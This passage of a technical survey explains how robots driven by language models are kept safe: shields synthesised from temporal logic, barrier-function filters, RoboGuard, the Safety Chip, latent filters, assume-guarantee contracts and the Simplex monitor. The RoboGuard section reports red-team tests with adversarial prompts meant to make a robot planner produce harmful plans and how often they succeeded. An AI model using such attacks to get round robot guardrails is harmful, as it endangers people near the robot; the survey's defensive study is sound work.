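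The language model picks the mode and one of five parameter sets that engineers defined, so it cannot switch the shield off or invent new limits. But it can pick the contact mode for someone who wanted no contact, so the guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs is the weakest of the three. The risk of injury also depends on what the robot is holding, because a force that is harmless through a screwdriver's handle can injure through its tip. The direction of the handle is set as a preference, which the shield does not enforce.

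Eighteen people, sixteen of them with experience in robotics, tried the system on a real arm. Of the eighteen, 83% agreed that it took their preferences into account, and 94% preferred it to a version that only tried to complete the task. All eighteen chose one of the two faster parameter sets over the one for beginners. The study measured satisfaction, so the argument for safety depends on the verification of the shield. In a separate simulation study, a query to the language model took 29 seconds on average, which is far too long for the model to react to a hand in the way, but the shield can react without the model.

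### Shields synthesised from temporal logic

Some limits involve more than distances, speeds and forces. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, presented at the conference KR 2026, generate a shield for a four-legged robot automatically from rules in temporal logic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, the speed from 0 to 15, the positions of the feet, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. The rules refer to these bits, for example:

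- G(terrain slippery ⇒ speed ≤ 3)
- G(slope > 8 ⇒ no gallop)
- G(battery < 2 ⇒ no jump)

A program treats the rules as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment's bits may take any permitted values, and the robot must then take an action that keeps every rule satisfiable forever. If the robot has a strategy that always wins, the program stores it as a finite table of states and transitions. Otherwise, the program reports that no shield can enforce the rules, and engineers have to change them before the robot moves.

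The game matters because an action can obey every rule now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose an additional rule limits speed changes to 4 levels per step. The terrain can turn slippery at any moment, and the speed must then be at most 3. The shield therefore has to keep the speed at or below 7 even on dry ground, a limit that an engineer could easily miss by checking each rule separately.

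Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 20 seconds on each of four simulated robots and counted rule violations.

| Source of the instructions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that receives explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 available. It also handled strange requests, such as "Show us how nervous you are". In those tests it changed about 7% of the actions, and the average speed fell by 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08 levels.

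The zeros confirm that the software works as designed, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents real danger, because Rodríguez and Sánchez counted violations of the same rules that the shield enforces. The unshielded robots had 104 instability events in the tests with strange requests, but there is no corresponding figure for the shielded robots, so the results do not show how many falls the rules prevent. Rodríguez and Sánchez acknowledge that sensor noise and the coarse encoding of the surroundings will need further work on a real robot.

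### Frozen robots, wrong measurements and unlisted harms

A safety filter can leave a robot stuck before it reaches its target. Suppose the flat side of a box lies between the gripper and its target, and the proposed velocity always points at the target. A barrier filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the box, and the sideways part carries the gripper along the box to the point opposite the target. There the whole velocity points into the box, so the filter removes all of it and the gripper stops. If the gripper is nudged to either side, it returns to the same point. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about this kind of trap.

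The remedy is to give the planner the same limits as the filter. An MPC controller with a long enough horizon can then plan a path around the box, so the filter seldom has to intervene. Where the language model itself proposes the actions, explanations can reduce repeated unsafe proposals, as they did by 59% in longer runs of *SafeTap*.

A safety filter can also help a robot complete its task, because a collision can ruin the task. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to a vision-language-action model and reports over 50% better obstacle avoidance and an increase of nearly 10% in task success. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested an extended version of the same filter with moving obstacles, and the results were more mixed. When the obstacle moved 30 cm and stopped, task success fell from 67.6% to 64.6%,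 but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 42.2% to 56.4%.

Errors in the model and the measurements are a more serious objection, and Agarwal's results show how much they can matter. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle, assuming the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids in its calculations fully enclose both objects. A separate vision-language model selects only the most critical obstacle, so the proof does not cover anything else on the table. Agarwal's filter also protects the wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle as it moves, but it leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a real arm, collisions fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, but with so few runs, the true collision rate with the filter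 could still be as high as 46%.

These collisions do not contradict the theorem, because Agarwal's system does not meet the theorem's conditions. The system estimates shapes from camera images, updates the obstacle's position only every fifth control step and approximates how the links move. If the quadratic program has no solution, the software sends the unfiltered command to the arm. Engineers could easily make the arm brake instead.

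A safety margin can cover errors of a known maximum size. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within a slightly larger set than the intended one. In the example with v ≤ 2d, if an unknown push adds up to 0.1 m/s towards the wall, the cart can pass the limit by at most 5 cm, so engineers can place the limit 5 cm in front of the wall. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem, with soft constraints, for a robot that has already left the states from which its filter can find a plan. This problem always has a solution and leads the robot back, although the robot may break the original limits on the way. Neither method helps with a mug that the cameras missed, because that error has no bound.

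The last objection is that a filter permits every harm that its limits do not describe, such as handing a hot pan to a child. Engineers can reply that broad limits prevent harms they don't name. Halving the top speed cuts the energy of any collision to a quarter, and a ban on carrying anything above 50 °C covers tea, soup and frying pans. But broad limits also rule out useful work, such as cooking a steak, and no limit on speed, force or temperature stops a robot from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

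## Safety rules interpreted by a language model and enforced formally

Many hazards depend on context. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop. The water may spill, whereas a dry sponge carried along the same path is harmless. A rule that treats all objects alike must either ban the sponge or allow the water.

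There are too many combinations of objects for engineers to write a separate rule for each. Brunke and colleagues use 12 spatial relationships, such as "above", "under" and "around". In a kitchen with 100 objects, the robot can carry any of them past any of the other 99, which makes 118,800 combinations to judge. A language model can judge each combination when it comes up, and a program can then enforce the result as strictly as a limit set by engineers. However, the robot is guaranteed to obey the rule only if the language model has interpreted it correctly.

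### Checking a plan with an automaton

Suppose a kitchen has the rule "after touching raw chicken, wash the gripper before touching the salad". To write it in temporal logic, engineers need the operator U, for "until". The formula φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment and that φ is true at every moment before then. The rule becomes

G(chicken ⇒ (¬salad U wash)),

where each symbol stands for an action in the robot's plan. The formula also requires the robot to wash the gripper at some point after touching the chicken, even if it never touches the salad.

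An *automaton* reads a plan one action at a time and keeps a single state, which records everything about the past that is needed to check the rule. Tumova and colleagues explain that a program can translate any formula in linear temporal logic, the version without time limits, into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. The automaton for this rule has three states, and the table shows which state follows each action.

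| Current state | chicken | wash | salad | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Dirty | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Dirty | Dirty | Clean | Violated | Dirty |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A finite plan satisfies the rule if it ends in Clean, the only *accepting* state. The plan "touch the chicken, light the stove, touch the salad" passes through the states Dirty, Dirty and Violated, so the program rejects it. If the robot washes the gripper before touching the salad, the plan ends in Clean and the program accepts it. The program also rejects a plan that stops after lighting the stove, because the robot never washes the gripper and the plan ends in Dirty.

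The same automaton can help find a plan. A program pairs every state of the robot's surroundings with every state of the automaton, then searches the resulting graph for a path to an accepting pair. Ten places and three automaton states give 30 pairs. If no path exists, no plan in this model satisfies the rule. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. Signal temporal logic adds distances and deadlines, and the corresponding questions are generally undecidable, meaning that no program can answer all of them.

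### RoboGuard

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025, revised in 2026), applies this kind of check to a wheeled robot's plans. RoboGuard's designers write general safety rules in English before the robot starts. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

One language model turns the user's instruction into a list of actions, such as going to a region or inspecting an object. A separate model receives the safety rules, a description of the actions the robot can take, and a map of the regions and objects it has recognised. It never receives the user's text, so that text cannot make it drop a rule. For each rule, the second model reasons step by step and writes one or more formulas about the robot's actions. If the map contains a construction area, for example, "avoid hazardous areas"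 can become G ¬goto(construction_area_1). A program joins the formulas with "and", builds the automaton and checks the proposed plan against it.

The theorem states that the checking module always provides a plan that is safe under these formulas, whatever plan the first model proposes. Each action corresponds to exactly one symbol, so the plan becomes a single sequence of symbols. The automaton accepts this sequence only if it satisfies the formulas. If the automaton rejects the plan, the algorithm returns the safety formulas instead. A robot that stays still satisfies any formula that only forbids actions.

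RoboGuard's designers state the condition themselves: safety depends on whether the inferred formulas match the designer's understanding of safety. An example in their own prompt shows how easily the two can differ. For rules against blocking a region a, the prompt suggests

G(goto(a) ⇒ F ¬goto(a)).

This is supposed to make the robot leave again, but the symbols describe actions, not positions. If the robot drives to a doorway and then inspects a sign beside it, the second action is not goto(doorway). The plan therefore satisfies the formula while the robot is still in the doorway.

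The RoboGuard tests used 70 prompts written to make the planner produce harmful plans. The prompts covered seven kinds of harm, and each ran in three simulated environments. With the most effective method of producing these prompts, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it, or about five of 210. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal state. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless test tasks. On a real robot, all 35 attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, although the true success rate with RoboGuard could be as high as 10%.

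According to the designers, the remaining failures occurred because the second model did not write suitable formulas. For instance, some tests required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. A better proof would not have prevented these failures. Another experiment, in simulated office buildings, supports the same conclusion. In it, the designers removed the second model's step-by-step reasoning, made its output more random, or did both.

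| Step-by-step reasoning | Randomness of the output | Unsafe plans carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lowest | 4.3% |
| Yes | Higher | 4.3% |
| No | Lowest | 12.8% |
| No | Higher | 25.7% |

The theorem holds for all four versions, but the worst version let through six times as many unsafe plans as the best. The proof rules out one source of error, but the measured rate of unsafe plans still depends on how well the language model interprets the rules.

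### Formulas that an expert checks first

If the interpretation is the weak point, a person can check it before the robot starts. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, GPT-4 translates safety rules from English into temporal logic, using a fixed vocabulary of objects, places and relationships. An expert then checks each formula, which is easier than writing one, even for experts.

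The Safety Chip checks each of the robot's actions and blocks any that would leave the automaton unable to reach an accepting state. In the kitchen example, it would let a robot with a dirty gripper light the stove, since the robot can still wash the gripper later, but it would not let the robot touch the salad. After blocking an action, it sends the language model an explanation of the problem, and the model proposes another action.

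Yang and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules concerned the order in which the robot may enter rooms, and the other covered household objects, such as "you must close the fridge if you have ever opened it".

| Method | Safe runs, rooms | Completed tasks, rooms | Safe runs, objects | Completed tasks, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
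| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Telling the language model about the rules helped much less than enforcing them. Mistranslations account for most of the difference between the last two rows and also made some tasks fail. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these errors.

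As in the SafeTap tests, Yang and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the system enforces, and the simulator gave the automaton the exact location of everything. They argue that the system can detect every violation in advance, assuming perfect knowledge of which statements are true and what each action will do. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task, the safety rate was again 100%, compared with 34% when the rules were only in the prompt. For that test, they assumed that the checked formulas contained no mistranslations and that the robot had no mechanical failures.

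Expert checking suits a factory, where the rules and objects seldom change. It would be impractical for RoboGuard because the language model writes new formulas whenever the map changes, and the robot would have to wait for an expert each time.

### Semantic barrier functions

Brunke and colleagues apply a language model's judgements to the continuous movement of a robot arm. Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images and labels each object. GPT-4o then judges whether each spatial relationship between the carried object and another object is safe, whether the arm should be cautious near the other object, and whether it may rotate the carried object. When the arm carries a cup of water near a laptop, the output is that holding the cup above the laptop is unsafe, and that the arm should be cautious and should not rotate the cup.

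A program turns "above the laptop" into a formula by copying the measured points on the laptop's surface, moving the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fitting a smooth shape around both sets of points. A function g equals 1 on the shape's surface and is less than 1 inside it. The control barrier function is h = g − 1, so a filter that prevents h from becoming negative keeps the gripper outside the shape.

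Suppose the shape is an ellipsoid that extends 20 cm to either side of its centre. If the gripper is level with the centre and 10 cm to the side, g is (10/20)² = 0.25, so the position is forbidden. At 24 cm, g is 1.44 and the position is allowed. For "caution", the program reduces how fast h may fall, so the arm approaches the boundary more slowly.

Barrier theory then guarantees that a gripper starting outside the forbidden shapes stays outside, provided that the objects do not move, the shapes are correct and the arm's joints move at exactly the commanded speeds. Under these assumptions, standing still satisfies all the barrier conditions, so the filter can always find a permitted command.

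The rule against rotating the cup has no such guarantee. Brunke and colleagues turn it into a penalty in the filter's objective, because a hard constraint could leave the filter without a solution. The proof therefore covers where the cup goes but not whether it tips over. In one experiment, the gripper's typical rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge.

Brunke and colleagues measured the quality of GPT-4o's judgements on a test set with more than 50 correct constraints. When prompted about one relationship at a time, the model found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of those it wrote were correct. At these rates, for every 100 necessary constraints, the model would miss one and add 66 unnecessary ones. Unnecessary constraints cause no spills, but they can prevent the robot from doing its job. When prompted for all the constraints at once, the model missed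 22%. They adjusted the prompt until the model was accurate enough on their validation data, so the results on new scenes may be worse.

They also recorded 40 movements of a real arm under human remote control. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it violated at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, none of the 40 movements violated a constraint. As with the Safety Chip, this shows that the enforcement works, but the count covers only constraints the system had generated, so it could not include a hazard that GPT-4o had overlooked.

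### A form for the language model to fill in

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter for wheeled robots that accepts safety instructions at any time, such as "don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o fills in a form instead of writing formulas. The form has five fields: the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning rate. A rule that does not fit the form needs a new field.

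The MPC filter simulates 50 random sequences of commands, generates new ones around the best, and repeats the process. The best sequence is the one with the largest safety margin at its worst moment. The filter replaces the robot's intended movement if that movement leaves too little margin.

Feng and colleagues state that recursive safety "is not formally guaranteed", because the filter looks only a short way ahead and its random search can miss a safe plan. They argue that this matters little in practice, since the robot can always stop quickly. Their simulated robot needs half a second to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s. If the surroundings are static and the motion model is exact, engineers could turn this argument into a proof by keeping a backup plan that ends with the robot at rest, but they would still need to test each new instruction before accepting it.

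The simulated tests covered 22 instructions with five runs each. In the table, a run counts as successful only if the robot also reached its goal.

| Type of instruction | Example | Runs that obeyed it | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go beneath | Avoid going beneath the table | 25 of 25 | 92% |
| Keep a distance | Keep 0.25 m away from cars | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Slow down | Move slowly near the sofa | 28 of 30 | 90% |
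| Combined | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 14 of 15 | 73% |
| Vague | Be extra careful near the stairs | 10 of 10 | 60% |

In another 20 runs with areas to avoid, such as a swimming pool, the robot never broke the rule. Altogether it broke three rules in 110 runs, even though the simulator supplied perfect measurements. The ten runs with vague instructions are too few to support strong claims, since the true violation rate could be as high as 31%.

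The printed formula for vague instructions contains an error that a units check would catch. The robot should count as safe if it is either far enough from the stairs or slow enough, but the formula subtracts the required distance from the speed term as well as the distance term. With a required distance of 0.5 m and a speed limit of 0.3 m/s, a robot near the stairs would have to drive 0.5 m/s below the limit, which is impossible without reversing. The formula therefore turns "drive slowly near the stairs" into "never go near the stairs". This makes the robot more cautious than intended, and the software may not contain the error.

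GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. It never gave a wrong answer without asking, which is encouraging, but the attempts covered only 12 instructions, each repeated five times.

### Latent filters, which have no written rule

Unlike the systems described so far, the one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) does not produce a rule that a person could read. A large neural network combines camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" into a list of 2,048 numbers, called a *latent*. A smaller network uses the latent to estimate whether a proposed action is safe.

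The estimate is based on *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which gives every state s a safety value:

V(s) = min(h(s), max V(f(s, a))).

Here h(s) is the current safety margin, f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and the maximum is over all actions. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the cart that is 22 cm from a wall at 1 m/s and cannot stop in time, h is still positive but V is already negative. A filter that used the exact V would be provably safe. Tabbara and colleagues train a network to approximate V by trial and error, and state that their filter does not guarantee the robot will obey the instruction.

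They tested the filter on two tasks, in which the arm moved a block or wiped up dirt, with 50 simulated scenes per task. The controller did not account for the objects the arm had to avoid.

| Task | Filter's information | Collisions, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Exact positions | 76% → 46% | 100% → 60% |
| Moving a block | Cameras | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |
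| Wiping | Exact positions | 84% → 48% | 62% → 9% |
| Wiping | Cameras | 84% → 72% | 62% → 6% |

These collision rates are far too high for use near people. In the block task, the filter had just as many collisions when it was given exact positions as when it used cameras, so poor vision cannot be the only cause. But one filter can respond to many instructions without an engineer writing a formula for each.

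Training such a filter on rules like "don't spill anything" also requires someone to label which situations count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven models that read text and images could do this labelling. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of failures, and several others classified almost everything as safe.

A latent filter can still have a statistical guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that do not take language instructions. It uses conformal prediction, under the usual assumption of exchangeability, to limit the average share of dangerous actions that a filter accepts, for example to 5%. If a backup controller can always keep the robot safe after the filter refuses an action, the same limit applies to the probability that a single step takes the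 robot out of the set of recoverable states.

With a poor latent, the filter may have to reject many safe actions to meet this bound. Mootz and colleagues measure this loss by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. Suppose there are two cells, one with 60 safe actions and the other with 40 safe and five dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action in the data has to reject the whole second cell, including 40% of all the safe actions.

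### The right rule on the wrong object

A correct rule protects an object only if the robot has detected the object and identified it correctly. RoboGuard writes no rule about people until its map contains a person. In one test on the real robot, the instructions were to collide with a person. RoboGuard let the robot explore because no one was on the map yet. Once the robot had detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that stopped it from driving towards them. If the cameras had missed the person, the automaton would have accepted the plan, and the theorem would still have been true. A robot therefore also needs a fixed filter that makes it stop for any obstacle, even one it can't identify.

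The system can also mislabel an object on the map. Brunke and colleagues' system compares each object with a standard list of categories and chooses the closest match, so a hearing aid on the table gets a name from the list even if none fits. If that name is "cup", the language model gets no indication that water should be kept away from it. Engineers could set a minimum similarity and treat every object below it as sensitive to water, heat and pressure. This would slow the robot in a cluttered room, and it would not help when a wrong match scores above the minimum.

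Position errors have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues list missed detections and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position among the causes of failure. If the estimate drifts by 30 cm, the forbidden area can move 30 cm away from the real object. A laser scanner might still prevent a collision with a car, but it may not detect a swimming pool as an obstacle, so the robot could drive into the pool without its filter registering a violation.

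If the system marks too large an area as forbidden, the robot may find no way through. Feng and colleagues found that this kept the robot from reaching its goal in 45% of runs with areas to avoid when they used an earlier filter, and in 5% when they used their own. Their system reduces the problem by combining two vision models, one that recognises many kinds of objects but draws rough outlines and one that draws accurate outlines.

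Latent filters have no map that people can inspect for such mistakes, so experimenters have to infer them from the robot's behaviour. Tabbara and colleagues sent the arm towards either an object the instruction told it to avoid or one it did not mention. With familiar objects in the block task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the unmentioned one in 74%, so the filter clearly distinguished between them. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 52% and 60%, so most of that distinction had disappeared.

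They also gave the filter instructions about a cube when the scene contained only cylinders in the relevant colours. In 64% of runs, the arm still picked up the blocks in the order the colours implied. This may be what the user wanted if they said "cube" by mistake. But if the instruction refers to something the robot has not found yet, the filter may apply it to the wrong object. In that case, it would be safer to stop and ask.

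Better recognition cannot solve every case. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter must make the same decision in any two situations that give it the same observation, even if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. A hot pan and a cold one can look identical to an ordinary camera, so the robot would need another source of information, such as a temperature sensor, to tell them apart.

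## Joining the guarantees into one claim about the robot

A controller can keep the gripper 10 cm from a hot mug only if the cameras have located the mug, and keeping that distance helps only if the language model named the right mug. To make one claim about the whole robot, engineers have to write down what each part relies on and show that another part provides it.

### A contract for each part

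*Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) defines an *assume-guarantee contract* as a set of variables V, such as a part's inputs and outputs, with the behaviours A the part assumes and the behaviours G it guarantees. The part fulfils the contract if G holds whenever A does. The idea comes from hardware and software verification, according to *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017). In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) applied the idea to vehicles that contain neural networks.

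The table gives a contract for each part of a kitchen robot like NARRATE, with a checker and a safety filter added.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lighting and the arm's speed are within the tested range | Every object within reach is on the map, with the right label and a position correct to within 1 cm |
| Language module | The map is right, and the instruction resembles the test instructions | The constraints are faithful and refer to the right objects |
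| Checker | The map and the motion model are right | Every problem it passes on is well formed, feasible from the current state and on time; otherwise the robot uses a fallback |
| Controller | The problem has passed the checker, the map is right, and disturbances stay within their bound | The arm satisfies every constraint at every moment |
| Filter | Every obstacle is on the map, and the brakes work | The arm stays within the engineers' limits on distance, speed and force, and commands within those limits pass unchanged |

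A part also fulfils its contract when the contract's assumptions are false. If the map puts the mug 15 cm from its true position and the gripper knocks it over, the controller has still fulfilled a contract that assumes an accurate map. Fulfilled contracts therefore prove nothing about the robot until someone has confirmed that every assumption is itself guaranteed.

### From contracts to the whole robot

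A part *breaks* its contract if its assumptions hold but its guarantee does not. Suppose no part does this, and the external conditions, such as working brakes and familiar instructions, hold throughout. The proof then goes forward in time:

1. Before the first movement, the arm is at rest and within all limits.
2. At each time step, the cameras update the map. They rely on the arm's speed up to now, which the filter has kept within its limit, so the map is right.
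3. The language module and the checker rely on the map and the external conditions, so any new problem is faithful, well formed, feasible and on time.
4. The controller and the filter now have everything they assume, so the arm satisfies the constraints and the speed limit until the next step.
5. The same argument applies at the next step. Because the constraints are faithful, the person would accept every movement as safe.

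The cameras work only when the arm moves slowly, and the filter that keeps the arm slow uses the cameras. The argument is not circular, because at each step the cameras depend only on past movement.

Harm therefore requires at least one broken contract or one false external condition, so

P(harm) ≤ the sum of P(part i breaks its contract) over all parts + P(an external condition fails).

This *union bound* is valid however the failures are related, because a case with two failures simply counts twice.

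Suppose the external conditions hold, and the language module breaks its contract on 5% of instructions, perception on 0.1%, and the checker, controller and filter on 0.01% each. The chance of harm per instruction is then at most the sum of these rates, 5.13%. Preventing the harms that the filter's limits exclude, such as a hard collision, requires only perception and the filter to work, so the chance of those harms is at most 0.11%, whatever the language module's error rate.

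*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) automates this bookkeeping. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, their composition holds with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, again by the union bound. The evidence for a contract can be a Lean proof, a set of simulations or an assumption.

The tool can also split the conditions, proving a contract where that is possible and testing only the rest. In a simulated emergency braking system, the sensor manufacturers' specifications and a proof covered 35% of the cases, so all the simulations tested the other 65%. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could claim that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the split. For a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% with the split and 99.61% without it.

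Part of this gain comes from trusting the specifications, and the results apply only to the simulated systems. The braking example assumes a 99% probability that the brakes work as specified, so testing other parts of the system could not raise the total probability above 99%.

A language module could use the same split. If 70% of a robot's instructions are fixed phrases that an ordinary program translates correctly, and the language model translates 95% of the others correctly, the module translates 0.7 · 100% + 0.3 · 95% = 98.5% of all instructions correctly.

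Each test result also has a confidence level, and Vin and colleagues multiply these levels, which requires independent evidence. Adding up how far each level falls short of 100%, then subtracting the total from 100%, doesn't require independence and gives almost the same answer. For two results at 99.9% confidence, both methods give about 99.8%. Neither calculation helps if all the tests use the same simulator and the simulator is wrong.

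### Where the chain breaks today

Nobody can yet fill in the contract table for a real kitchen. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for such machines in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* and warn that a failure at any boundary between parts can invalidate guarantees established elsewhere.

The language module has the weakest guarantee. For a new instruction, engineers have at best a statistical bound, and it concerns whether the formula matches what labellers wrote, not what the person giving the instruction meant. A second language model that interprets safety rules has the same gap, as *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* acknowledges for RoboGuard. The theory that Du and Chan outline requires a bound on the language model's error, which no one has supplied either.

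The combined claim requires the most from perception. The proof by Hafez and colleagues assumes that the robot instantly senses every obstacle, which no camera maker guarantees. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the map. In that case, everything the planner proves may hold for the map but not for the actual street.

Sometimes one part of the robot provides a different kind of guarantee from the one another part needs. The controller needs a position error below 1 cm at every moment, but camera tests may show only that the error stays below 1 cm in 99.99% of frames. At ten frames a second, the error then exceeds 1 cm about once every 17 minutes. Engineers need either an error bound that holds for whole tasks or a controller that tolerates a few bad frames in a row.

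Information can also be lost between parts. If the vision system assigns a 60% probability to an object being a mug and 40% to it being a lit candle, but sends only "mug", no later part can allow for the candle. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every message between parts include its units, coordinate system, uncertainty and period of validity, and that parts be able to return "unknown". With the uncertainty included, the checker could apply the rules for both mugs and lit candles.

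### A worked example with ten instructions

Suppose the language module has a 95% chance of translating each instruction correctly, a typical target for conformal coverage, and a person gives ten instructions while cooking. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten translations are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, the union bound guarantees only 1 − 10 · 0.05 = 50%. The actual probability is 50% if no session ever has more than one error, and 95% if an error in one translation always means errors in all ten. To guarantee a 99% chance that all ten are correct, however the errors are related, the module would need to translate each instruction correctly with a probability of 99.9%.

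A wrong translation is not always harmful. Suppose a model translates 1,000 instructions and gets 50 wrong. Of these errors, 24 would only spoil the task, 20 would cause a collision or excessive speed, and 6 would cause harm that depends on meaning. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published such a breakdown for a current model.

Without a filter, 26 of the 1,000 instructions would lead to harm, so the bound for ten instructions is 26%. A working filter removes the 20 physical cases, leaving 0.6% per instruction, or 6% for ten. Adding the failures of the other parts from the earlier example (0.13% per instruction) raises the bound for ten to 7.3%. The chance that all ten translations are correct is still 60%, because the filter corrects movements, not formulas.

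| Mistake in the generated problem | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|
| The gripper must stay within 10 cm of the mug, not outside | The arm stops before it hits the mug |
| The speed is 5 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s | The arm moves at the speed limit |
| The distance is 6 cm instead of 10 cm, and the filter's own limit is 5 cm | None |
| No constraint keeps the pan level | None |
| The arm hands a hot pan to a child, slowly | None |
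| No subtask turns off the stove | None |

Raising the filter's distance limit to 10 cm would correct the 6 cm mistake, but the next person may ask for 15 cm. The last three mistakes are harder to catch, because limits on distance, speed and force do not cover tilt, temperature, children or stoves. Engineers would have to add new kinds of limit or reduce the number of wrong translations.

### One cause, several failures

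Redundancy seems an easy way to reduce wrong translations. Suppose the language model writes a wrong formula for 5% of instructions, and a second call to the same model checks each formula but misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of instructions end with an undetected error.

But the writer and the checker have the same training and the same description of the scene, so one mistake can affect every step that relies on the model. If the model doesn't infer that a full frying pan must stay level, it leaves that constraint out of the formula, finds nothing missing when it checks the formula, and finds no hazard when it interprets the safety rules.

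Suppose 40% of the wrong formulas have a cause that always misleads the checker too, and the checker misses 10% of the rest. The rate of undetected errors is then 5% · (0.4 + 0.6 · 0.1) = 2.3%, almost five times the earlier figure. With three such checks in a row, the rate would be 0.005% if the checks failed independently, but the shared causes alone contribute 2%.

Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. For ordinary machines, a draft ISO technical report represents it by a factor β, the share of failures that affect both channels of a redundant system. The 40% above plays the same role. When failures have common causes, it is a mistake to multiply their probabilities, but the union bound is still valid because it only adds them.

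A single perception error can cause both the language module and the filter to fail. If the cameras miss a glass door, the language module omits it from the constraints, and a filter that uses the same map omits it too. Because these failures have the same cause, their rates can't simply be multiplied. A 2% rate of dangerous formulas and a 0.01% rate of filter failures would give a combined rate of two in a million only if the failures were independent.

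Another company's language model would probably share many of these causes, and it would receive the same map. Checks that use a different kind of evidence are better. A solver can check a formula against the engineers' rules without any training text, a thermometer in the gripper measures heat that a camera cannot see, and a bumper detects the glass door. RoboGuard removes one cause by keeping the user's text away from the model that interprets the rules, but both of its models use the same map.

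Engineers can also measure the overlap by giving the writer and the checker the same labelled instructions and counting how often both fail on the same one. By the 3/p rule, about 600 tests with no joint failure would show that joint failures occur in fewer than 0.5% of instructions. The person who labels the instructions must have thought of keeping the pan level.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has long given engineers a way to use a controller they can't verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. The *high-performance controller* runs the machine in normal operation but has no safety guarantee. The *safe controller* is simple and only handles dangerous situations. A *monitor* selects which of them controls the machine. The architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers on critical systems and to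 update software while a system was running.

In a robot with a language module, the high-performance side includes the language model, the constraints it writes and the controller that follows them. Zheng and colleagues describe this design as separating capability from authority. The language module can propose anything, but its proposals move the motors only while the monitor's conditions hold.

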